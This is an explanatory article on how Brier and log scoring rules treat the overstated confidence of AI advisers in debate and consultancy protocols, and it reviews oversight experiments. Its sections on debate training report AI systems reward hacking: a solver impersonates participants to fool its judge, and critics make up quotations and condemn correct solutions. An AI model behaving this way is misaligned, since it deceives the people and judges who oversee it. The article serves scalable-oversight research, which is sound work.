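# Scoring the Stated Confidence of AI Advisers in Debate and Consultancy

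## How a stated probability is scored, and who receives the score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a reward or a penalty. Meteorologists devised the early ones to grade weather forecasts, and researchers now apply them to AI advisers, which are AI systems that give a judge an answer, an argument or a forecast. The judge is the person or weaker model that must decide whether to believe the adviser. An adviser overstates its confidence if, for example, it says it is 95% sure of a claim when its evidence supports 70%. How this affects the adviser's reward depends on which number the protocol scores and who receives the score. Some common arrangements don't penalize overstatement, and others reward it.

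Gaps of roughly this size are common. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, asked each model for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence in the top tenth of the scale, it averaged about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. On the clean version of the test, the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its stated confidence. The gap can be far wider on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean stated chance of resolving a conjecture was 0.617, but its actual rate was 0.103. Neither result proves overstatement in the strict sense, because a model may misread its own evidence, but a judge who trusts the stated number is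 misled in either case.

### Debate, consultancy and reward

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer before a judge, who may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the judge's position, so much ordinary chatbot use is consultancy. In debate, two advisers argue against each other before the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, reasoning that a debater gains little from a claim its opponent can convincingly refute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from another use of the word "debate", in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then vote, without a judge to weigh the arguments.

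Developers can use the numbers from both protocols in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving each of its outputs a numerical reward and making highly rewarded outputs more likely. In a widespread version called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces models that only sound truthful. They designed their version of consultancy as a worst case of this problem, with the consultant arguing for the wrong answer half the time.

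An adviser rewarded for convincing people has no reason to state 70% if 95% is more convincing. One remedy is to base part of the reward on how the stated probability compares with the truth, and the choice of formula then matters a great deal.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if any other statement gives a worse expected score. The expected score is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Some authors write scores as rewards, where higher is better, and others as penalties, where lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work uses penalties.

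Plausible rules can fail the test badly. One such rule penalizes an adviser by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An adviser whose evidence supports 70% and who says so expects a penalty of 0.42. If it says 95%, it expects 0.32, and if it claims certainty, it expects 0.30, the lowest possible. The rule therefore rewards exaggeration, although it appears to punish it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same warning about the closely related linear score, which rewards a forecaster with the probability it placed on what happened.

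The zero-one score, which counts right and wrong answers, is proper but not strictly proper because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it depends only on which side of a threshold the forecast falls. With the threshold at 50%, statements of 70% and 95% earn the same score, so a developer who grades an adviser on accuracy alone does not penalize it for overstating its confidence.

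### The Brier score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability, q, and the outcome, y, which is 1 or 0. The penalty is (q − y)², and lower is better. The probability the evidence supports is written p. Brier wanted to stop forecasters at the US Weather Bureau from "playing the system", that is, from announcing something other than what they expected because it would score better.

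With probability p the claim is true and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is false and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the claim itself, and nothing the adviser states can change it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstatement, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Honest reporting is therefore the only optimal policy, which makes the rule strictly proper.

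For the adviser with p = 0.7, the unavoidable part of the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Stating 95% adds 0.25² = 0.0625, for a total of 0.2725, about 30% more than the penalty for honestly stating 70%. Stating 50% would give a total of 0.25, so the overconfident adviser does worse than one that has no evidence and says 50%.

An adviser who states 95% when the evidence supports 70% gets a worse score on average, but a better one on most single claims. When the claim is true, which happens seven times in ten, the exaggeration lowers the penalty from 0.09 to 0.0025. When the claim is false, it raises the penalty from 0.49 to 0.9025. Over a hundred independent claims of this kind, the exaggeration adds an expected 6.25 points to the total penalty, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the difference shows up fairly reliably in a long record and hardly at all in a short one. Because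 the score squares the error, small exaggerations add very little. Stating 75% instead of 70% raises the expected penalty by 0.0025 per claim, a twenty-fifth of the increase from stating 95%.

The same algebra applies to a record of past claims if p is the fraction that came true. Khaitan and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.351 for the model's predictions about its own success on the conjectures. Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and stating 10.3% every time about 0.09. Most of the 0.351 comes from stated probabilities that were far too high.

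A good score requires more than calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims made at 80% are true 80% of the time. Brier illustrated this with ten forecasts, after which it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but little help in deciding which days to carry an umbrella, and would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, which is better, because they distinguished wet days from dry ones. (Brier added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double those of the formula above.)

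In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the Brier score to the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### The log score

The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: log q if the claim is true and log(1 − q) if it is false. Higher is better and the maximum is zero. It is also strictly proper. The expected loss from stating q in place of p is a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

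$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which, like the squared gap, is zero only when q equals p. With logarithms to base 2, stating 95% on 70% evidence costs 0.47 on average. The two rules agree that the honest number is best, and differ in how they treat a confident mistake.

| Stated probability, when the evidence supports 70% | Brier penalty if the claim is false | Expected Brier penalty | Log score if the claim is false | Expected log score |
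|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.21 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.27 | −4.32 | −1.35 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.29 | −6.64 | −2.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 | −∞ | −∞ |

The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, so an adviser that raises its stated probability from 99% to 100% adds almost nothing to the penalty it would receive if wrong. The log score has no lower limit, so one false claim at 100% gives an infinitely bad score, and no number of later successes can repair the average. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) allows only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 so that its proof of propriety holds. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use log scores in their mathematics but compute with Brier scores to avoid the infinities. A designer who worries most about advisers being nearly certain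 and wrong has a reason to prefer the log score, but will probably need to cap the probabilities an adviser may state.

Both proofs assume that the adviser cares only about its expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that the quadratic rule is not proper for a risk-averse adviser.

### Which number the protocol scores

In a protocol with an adviser and a judge, a designer can score the judge's probability against the truth, score the adviser by the judge's final probability, or score the adviser's own stated probability against the truth. Only the third option penalizes the adviser for overstatement itself.

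The experiment of Michael and colleagues used the judge's probability in two ways. Its questions concerned short stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Each question had two possible answers, one of them correct, and the experimenters assigned the debaters a side each at random. The judge gave a probability for each answer at every turn, visible to the debaters, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

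$$S_{\text{judge}} = \log_2(\text{final probability on the correct answer}) - 0.05\,t,$$

where t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and finished at 70% on the correct answer would get −0.51 − 0.10 = −0.61. One who said 50% at the outset and stopped would get −1.

The penalty for extra rounds does not depend on the probability the judge states, so the scoring rule remains strictly proper. The penalty was meant to stop judges from prolonging the session until the debaters had revealed most of the story. It is mild, at 0.05 per round, so a judge at 90% benefits from another round even if it raises their confidence only to 92%. The scores went on a leaderboard but did not affect the judges' hourly pay.

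Each debater's score was

$$S_{\text{debater}} = \log_2(\text{judge's final probability on that debater's assigned answer}).$$

This formula looks like the log score, but it measures how well a debater persuades the judge. The judge chooses the probability inside the logarithm, but the debater receives the score. That probability is for the answer the experimenters assigned to the debater, whether or not the answer is correct. The log score is proper because a forecaster must choose a probability before knowing which outcome will determine the score, and so must weigh the gain from one outcome against the loss from the other. A debater faces no such trade-off, because its answer is fixed from the start and a higher probability for that answer always gives it a higher score.

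If a debater defending the false answer moves the judge from 50% to 80% confidence in that answer, the debater's score rises from −1 to −0.32, and the judge's score, before any deduction for rounds, falls from −1 to −2.32. The logarithm affects only how much each step of persuasion adds to the debater's score. Moving the judge from 10% to 20% adds as much as moving the judge from 50% to 100%.

Michael and colleagues chose this design deliberately. They wanted debaters who would try hard to win, and relied on the opponent to expose false claims. But the debater's formula has no term for a stated confidence such as "95% sure". Such a statement affects the debater's score only by influencing the judge, and the debater benefits if the judge believes it.

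The comparison is clearest when the judge adopts whatever probability the adviser states. The figures below are expected base-2 log scores for a claim that is 70% likely given the evidence.

| What the protocol scores | Who receives the score | Adviser states 70% | Adviser states 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability against the truth | Judge | −0.88 | −1.35 |
| Judge's probability on the adviser's side | Adviser | −0.51 | −0.07 |
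| Adviser's own probability against the truth | Adviser | −0.88 | −1.35 |

When the protocol scores only the judge against the truth, an adviser's exaggeration worsens the judge's score. The same exaggeration raises the adviser's reward by 0.44 if the protocol rewards the adviser according to the judge's belief.

Real judges are less credulous than this, but their confidence is a poor substitute for the truth. In the consultancy sessions reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell.

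A good score for the judge also does not show that the adviser has the right incentives. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the adviser says. Such a judge would score very well with today's mostly truthful models, even though the protocol would provide no oversight. They propose measuring the adviser's incentive directly, as the score it would earn arguing for the true answer minus the score it would earn arguing for the false one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the adviser argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the adviser argues for that instead, the difference in natural logarithms is about 0.29 in favour of truth. This is a useful test of whether persuasion rewards encourage an adviser to argue for the true answer, but it does not measure how confident the adviser claimed to be.

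Scoring the adviser's own probability places more requirements on the protocol. In Wu's *Trustworthy AI* (2025), the designer announces the scoring rule, the forecaster reports a probability, the outcome occurs, and the forecaster receives its score. Someone must therefore be able to establish the outcome, and, as *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) stresses, the adviser's report must not alter it. Wu's framework also assumes that an AI system maximises its expected score, but whether training on Brier rewards produces that behaviour is an empirical question.

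Adding such a score to a persuasion reward is also weaker medicine than it sounds. Suppose the credulous judge is still there, and the adviser receives the logarithm of the judge's final probability plus λ times its own log score. Setting the derivative of the expected total to zero gives the statement that pays best,

$$q = \frac{1+\lambda p}{1+\lambda}.$$

When the evidence supports a probability of 70%, an adviser that weights its own score and persuasion equally does best by stating 85%. If it weights its own score nine times as heavily as persuasion, it does best by stating 73%.

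## The case for relying on an opponent

To score an adviser's own probability, someone must first find out what was true. Supporters of debate hope to avoid that step. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents by self-play, with a model competing against copies of itself in a zero-sum game judged by a human. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to look for faults in what the other says. In an example from OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, an agent researches holidays and recommends Alaska. A person who hasn't done the research can't easily tell whether that is the best choice. But if a second agent disagrees, the two can narrow their dispute to simpler and simpler factual points until they reach one that the person can check. According to Michael and colleagues, this favours the truth only if lying is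 harder than refuting a lie.

The same reasoning applies to overstatement. An adviser whose evidence supports 70% gains 0.44 in base-2 log reward by stating 95% to a credulous judge. If an opponent exposes the exaggeration and the judge's probability drops to 30%, the adviser scores 1.22 lower than if it had honestly stated 70%. In this example, overstating lowers the adviser's expected reward once the opponent exposes it more than about 27% of the time. The opponent can therefore discourage overstatement without the judge looking up the truth or anyone scoring the adviser's stated confidence.

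That calculation assumes the opponent leaves honest statements alone. If it can talk the judge down from an honest 70% just as often as from an exaggerated 95%, the adviser does better by exaggerating unless the opponent always succeeds. This is because both statements do equally badly when the attack succeeds, but the exaggerated one does better when the attack fails. An opponent that defeats half of all honest statements would have to defeat more than 63% of exaggerated ones to deter exaggeration. A fierce opponent is therefore useful only if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones.

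### Judges with and without an opponent

Early experiments made it fairly easy for debaters to expose false claims. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid short stories from the judge, but their software marked genuine quotations, so a debater could refute a false claim by quoting the relevant line. The team recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters at New York University, and ran 413 sessions, some with people arguing and some with GPT-4. When people argued, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants assigned the false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

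Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone adviser has to rely on quotations because its claims have little credibility by themselves, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to rebut it. If so, debate is having the effect its supporters want. Even so, judges who finished a human debate at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

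When GPT-4 did the arguing, the advantage disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for false answers, and judges did better then (87%) than when it argued for true ones (74%). Later experiments with AI debaters were more favourable to debate. In one described by Quanta Magazine, AI judges were right 76% of the time after hearing debaters trained to be persuasive, against 54% without a debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. Michael explains in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that they used a calibrated judge because an AI judge in earlier work had believed consultants about 90% of the time.

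People judging a story they have never read have no prior opinion of it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy on a subject about which people already had firm views, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o supplied the arguments, and 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical, completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

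Most of debate's advantage came from the mainstream judges, whose accuracy was 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptical judges reached 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), so the experiment is weak evidence that an opponent helps sceptics more than a lone adviser does. Judges' stated confidence was also better after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). A judge who always gave 50% would score 0.25, which is much better than the consultancy score and only slightly worse than the debate score.

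The October 2026 comparison, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both people and AI models as judges. The claims concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Groups of judges who voted after the debate did better, reaching 65.3% when the researchers weighted the votes by confidence.

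AI judges showed no such pattern. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. To explain this, the researchers propose that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The relevant facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, whereas no judge can know a hidden story in advance. The researchers also suggest that the gap between debater and judge must be neither too small, as it may have been for Claude Sonnet 4, nor too large, as it was for Gemma. They did not deliberately vary that gap, however.

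The two studies had different results for AI judges with assigned beliefs. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges given human-like personas reached 78.5% after debate, well above the human judges. In the October comparison, AI judges with assigned beliefs ended close to the human level.

| Who argued, and about what | Judge | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
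| People, on hidden short stories | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4, on hidden short stories | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, on COVID-19 claims | People | 70% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on science and technology | People | 58% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on science and technology | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 77% |

### Half the consultants argue for a falsehood

Every consultancy figure in that table comes from an experiment that assigned consultants the false answer about half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that beating such a baseline shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that this applies to their own experiments, in which debate beat consultancy on every task.

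We can roughly estimate how much this matters from the results of Rahman and colleagues. Their judges reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth, and about 37% where it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held, consultancy would match debate's 70% accuracy once consultants argued for the truth about 70% of the time. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its own side on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time.

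Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes a fairer baseline, in which the consultant picks its own answer and is trained to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to argue for on average, the consultant learns to pick them. Roger argues that this could even beat debate, for example when the judge's reactions are erratic. The false side may then win any one debate by chance, but a consultant that can't predict when this will happen does best by always choosing the truth.

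In a reply to the post, a researcher who had used the even split defended it as a way of measuring supervision, because it stops a judge from scoring well by simply deferring. Another commenter doubted that truth has any advantage when a non-expert hears only one side. A capable model could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and the flaw might show only when the two were compared.

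Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments on nine tasks support the second reply. When consultants chose their own answers, judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When an opponent attacked the chosen answer, judges did a little worse if it was right and much better if it was wrong. So an opponent contributes something that a free choice of side does not. But on tasks without a hidden text, debate gave weak judges little or no advantage over answering by themselves.

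The May 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used the fairer baseline from the start. A model solved competitive programming problems or abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and a weaker model, acting as judge, labelled each solution right or wrong, as it would if the labels were used as training rewards. The solver defended its own solution in consultancy, and debate added a critic that could agree or disagree. The researchers scored the labels by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by always approving.

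Debate improved that measure by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no effect in the other two. Where it helped, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. It helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Without a critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and had started to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Further rounds of rebuttal made almost no difference.

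This is good evidence that a second opinion helps, but weaker evidence for the incentive argument, because the critic could agree with the solver and no one trained it to win.

### Training critics to win

Testing whether an opponent disciplines an adviser requires training both on the judge's verdicts and seeing what they learn. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking here means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and kept a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed.

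One model played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, the critic responded to it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team had the true answers but used them only to measure results, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated other participants, for example by adding comments in the judge's voice. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

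| What supplied the reward | Solver's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on an AI judge and training on true answers, but the gap is under five percentage points, so the gain is about two. Kenton and colleagues are right to care more about the stability, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot stop training at the right moment.

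The critic behaved less well. In a post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that it used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject solutions for a catastrophic, "irrefutable" flaw. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. But it got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct, and by late training it rarely conceded. When the team handicapped the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution. The critic was overstating its case in just the way that an opponent is supposed to deter.

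In preliminary runs with no limit on the critic's visible output, the critic won on almost every problem and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

A smaller experiment from July 2026, which they discuss as concurrent work, supports this. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B debaters on the harder problems in a standard competition mathematics dataset, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic spoke once in the short version, while in the long version the solver then replied and the critic spoke again. The solver's accuracy rose in both versions, ending between the levels reached by training on the judge alone and by training on true answers.

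After about 50 training steps of the long version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it had begun to reject correct solutions. Critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the long version, they would first agree that a solution looked right, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. A stronger judge slowed the decline but did not stop it. These results come from a single random seed.

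Kenton and colleagues point out that the July model had nearly mastered its problems before training began, and they think this led the researchers to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. That may account for some of the difference but can't account for all of it, because DeepMind's own critic took over in the same way until the team capped its output.

A critic may not need training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and keeping those that the judge scored as most successful. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, fixed critics did no better than no critic, and DeepMind concluded that training the critic together with the model it critiques is essential. Arcadia's result doesn't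 settle the matter, because selection applies weaker pressure than training and the main test covered only 28 questions. If the result holds, though, developers could keep most of the benefit of a critic without rewarding it for winning, and so avoid giving it a reason to lie.

### The defence of a one-sided critic

Brown-Cohen and Kenton answer complaints about the critic by pointing out that, after training, they keep only the solver's first response and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who makes the strongest available argument whether or not it is correct. On this view, the protocol works as intended even if the critic lies, provided the solver's first answer improves.

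The solver's results partly support them. Its accuracy improved in both experiments, even in the July runs where the judge was rejecting correct solutions. One likely reason is that this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose harsh critiques cut the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 60% to 10%. Correct solutions still earn more reward, so the solver still learns to produce them, even though the judge now rejects most of them.

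But the margin in that example has shrunk from 30 points to 20, and it would disappear if the critic became persuasive enough to win every time. Something like this seems to have happened in DeepMind's runs without a cap. The defence therefore applies to a critic that exaggerates within limits, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge this and say that the critic's behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

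The defence also does not help a judge who needs the verdict itself. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that developers might sometimes run the full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour. The critic's false claims would then reach whoever is making the decision, and a judge like the one in the July experiment would reject good answers.

The July researchers blame the rules, under which the critic gains nothing by being honest and speaks last. They suggest a large penalty for the critic whenever the solver can show that a critique is spurious, and simultaneous closing statements so that neither side has the last word. Unlike DeepMind's word limit, the penalty would punish the critic for exaggerating.

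Someone still has to decide which critiques are spurious. If the weak judge decides, the solver gains by calling every critique spurious, and a judge misled by a false critique may also be misled by a false reply. In DeepMind's runs with the handicapped judge, letting the solver reply to the critic kept the judge's verdicts more accurate and brought the solver nearly to the level it reached under the normal judge. But the solver also started using capitals, bold type and accusations against the critic.

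If true answers decide the penalty, it is reliable, but a developer who has those answers can train the solver on them directly. The critic may also still struggle to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The model could evidently tell whether a solution was correct more easily than it could convince the judge.

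Neither training study reports how confident the solver claimed to be. DeepMind's judge ruled on whether the final answer was correct, so a solver that presented a guess as a certainty lost nothing if the guess was right. An opponent can point to the error in a false claim, unless the argument is so convoluted that neither side can locate it. But when an adviser states 95% confidence on evidence that supports 70%, the claim is true seven times in ten, and then there is no false answer to expose. The opponent would have to attack the stated number itself, and the DeepMind protocol rewarded it only for getting the answer rejected. After deployment, the user reads the solver's first response with no opponent present, as in consultancy, and the training never compared the confidence expressed in that response with the truth.

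## The case for scoring the adviser's own probabilities

The researchers who developed debate ran into the problem of stated confidence early on. In 2019 a team at OpenAI had people argue about short, confusing physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Under the rules described in *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), the judge assessed only the small claim to which the debaters had narrowed their dispute, and that decision determined who won the whole debate.

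Such rules fail when the honest answer is a probability. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, imagine a claim with a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. In the 98% of cases where the claim turns out to be true, the higher number looks better, so a debater trained to win learns to say 99.99%. They addressed this by scoring both debaters' probabilities with a proper scoring rule and training each debater to maximize its expected score rather than its number of wins.

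### The 98% example in numbers

Barnes and Christiano describe their score informally as the "amount of evidence for one debater over another", which amounts to the difference between the two log scores. If the claim is true, the exaggerating debater gains log₂(0.9999/0.98), or 0.029 bits, on the honest one. If it is false, the honest debater gains log₂(0.02/0.0001), or 7.64 bits. Honesty is therefore worth, on average,

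$$0.02 \times 7.64 - 0.98 \times 0.029 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits per claim.}$$

One false claim cancels the exaggerator's gains on more than 260 true ones. The honest debater also does better under the Brier score, but only slightly.

| | States 98% | States 99.99% | Average advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score if the claim is true | −0.029 | −0.0001 | |
| Log score if the claim is false | −5.64 | −13.29 | |
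| Expected log score | −0.141 | −0.266 | 0.12 |
| Brier penalty if the claim is true | 0.0004 | 0.00000001 | |
| Brier penalty if the claim is false | 0.9604 | 0.9998 | |
| Expected Brier penalty | 0.0196 | 0.0200 | 0.0004 |

An adviser who believes a claim is 98% likely to be true but reports 99.99% raises the expected Brier penalty by 2% and nearly doubles the expected loss under the log score. The Brier score is strictly proper, but it does very little to deter overstatement near certainty because the added penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is about two percentage points. The log score responds more strongly because it depends on the ratio between the chances of error, which the adviser has understated by a factor of 200. That factor matters to someone deciding whether to check the claim. If a mistake would cost $100,000, a 2% chance of error justifies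 spending up to $2,000 on a check, and a 0.01% chance justifies up to $10.

Long arguments consist largely of near-certain claims. Barnes and Christiano drew partial argument trees for their physics questions, with about 30 claims in each, and the widest disagreement over any bottom-level claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. If a conclusion depends on 30 steps, each with a 98% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold, it has a 55% chance of being right. A debater who states 99.99% for every step implies a 99.7% chance. Across all 30 steps, this exaggeration adds at most 0.012 to the expected Brier penalty and up to 3.7 bits to the expected log penalty.

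Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. A debater may know that claims A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. If it states 50% for each separately, it hides what it knows, because multiplying the two implies a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters state later probabilities on the assumption that earlier answers are correct. The debater would give A 50%, and B 0% if A is true.

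Scoring also helps with a worry from the team's earlier work, that a judge who rewards only completely honest play gives a model in training no reason to become slightly less dishonest. With a log score, every step towards the honest probability raises the model's expected score. If the evidence supports 98%, lowering the stated confidence from 99.99% to 99.9% cuts the expected loss from exaggeration from 0.12 bits to 0.06, and lowering it to 99% cuts the loss to 0.006. A designer who caps stated confidence at 99% to avoid enormous log penalties gives up most of this deterrent, but also limits the exaggeration in this example to one percentage point. The cap also prevents an adviser from stating 99.99% when the evidence supports it.

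### Scoring well and beating a rival

A proper scoring rule does not encourage debaters to state their true probabilities if the developer rewards only the debater with the better score. If a single claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who states 99.99% will outscore one who states 98% in 98 cases out of 100.

Longer contests weaken this incentive, but how much depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the two debaters give these same probabilities for 100 independent claims. Under the log score, the exaggerator wins only if every claim is true, which happens about 13% of the time. Under the Brier score, the exaggerator also wins narrowly when exactly one claim is false, which raises the total to about 40%. In contests of 34 claims or fewer, the exaggerator wins more often than not under either rule.

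Forecasters have faced the same problem in contests with a single prize. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied a milder case, in which forecasters receive a proper score but also care about beating a rival. They show that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Even a slight interest in winning can make exaggeration worthwhile. If a forecaster believes an event is 98% likely and expects its rival to report 98%, and a tie splits the prize, then reporting 98.1% instead of 98% raises its chance of winning from one half to 98% and adds one millionth to its expected Brier penalty.

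Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a forecaster who gains by beating someone may have well-calibrated beliefs and still look overconfident. A poor calibration record is therefore weak evidence about what such an adviser believes. Lichtendahl and Winkler also show that a decision maker who understands how such an adviser exaggerates can correct for it and end up well calibrated.

A forecaster's reward can depend on its rivals' scores without giving it a reason to misreport. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) subtract the average of the other forecasters' scores from each forecaster's own score. Better forecasters still earn more, but no forecaster can change the amount subtracted from its own score, so each does best by reporting honestly. With two debaters and the log score, each debater receives its own score minus its opponent's,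 which is the reward Barnes and Christiano use. Lichtendahl and Winkler propose joint scoring rules meant to make competing forecasters cooperate, and prove that these are also strictly proper.

### When persuasion also pays

A reward for persuasion pulls the stated number up even without a rival. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an adviser receives the Brier penalty but also earns k times its stated probability q. If the evidence supports p, its expected reward is

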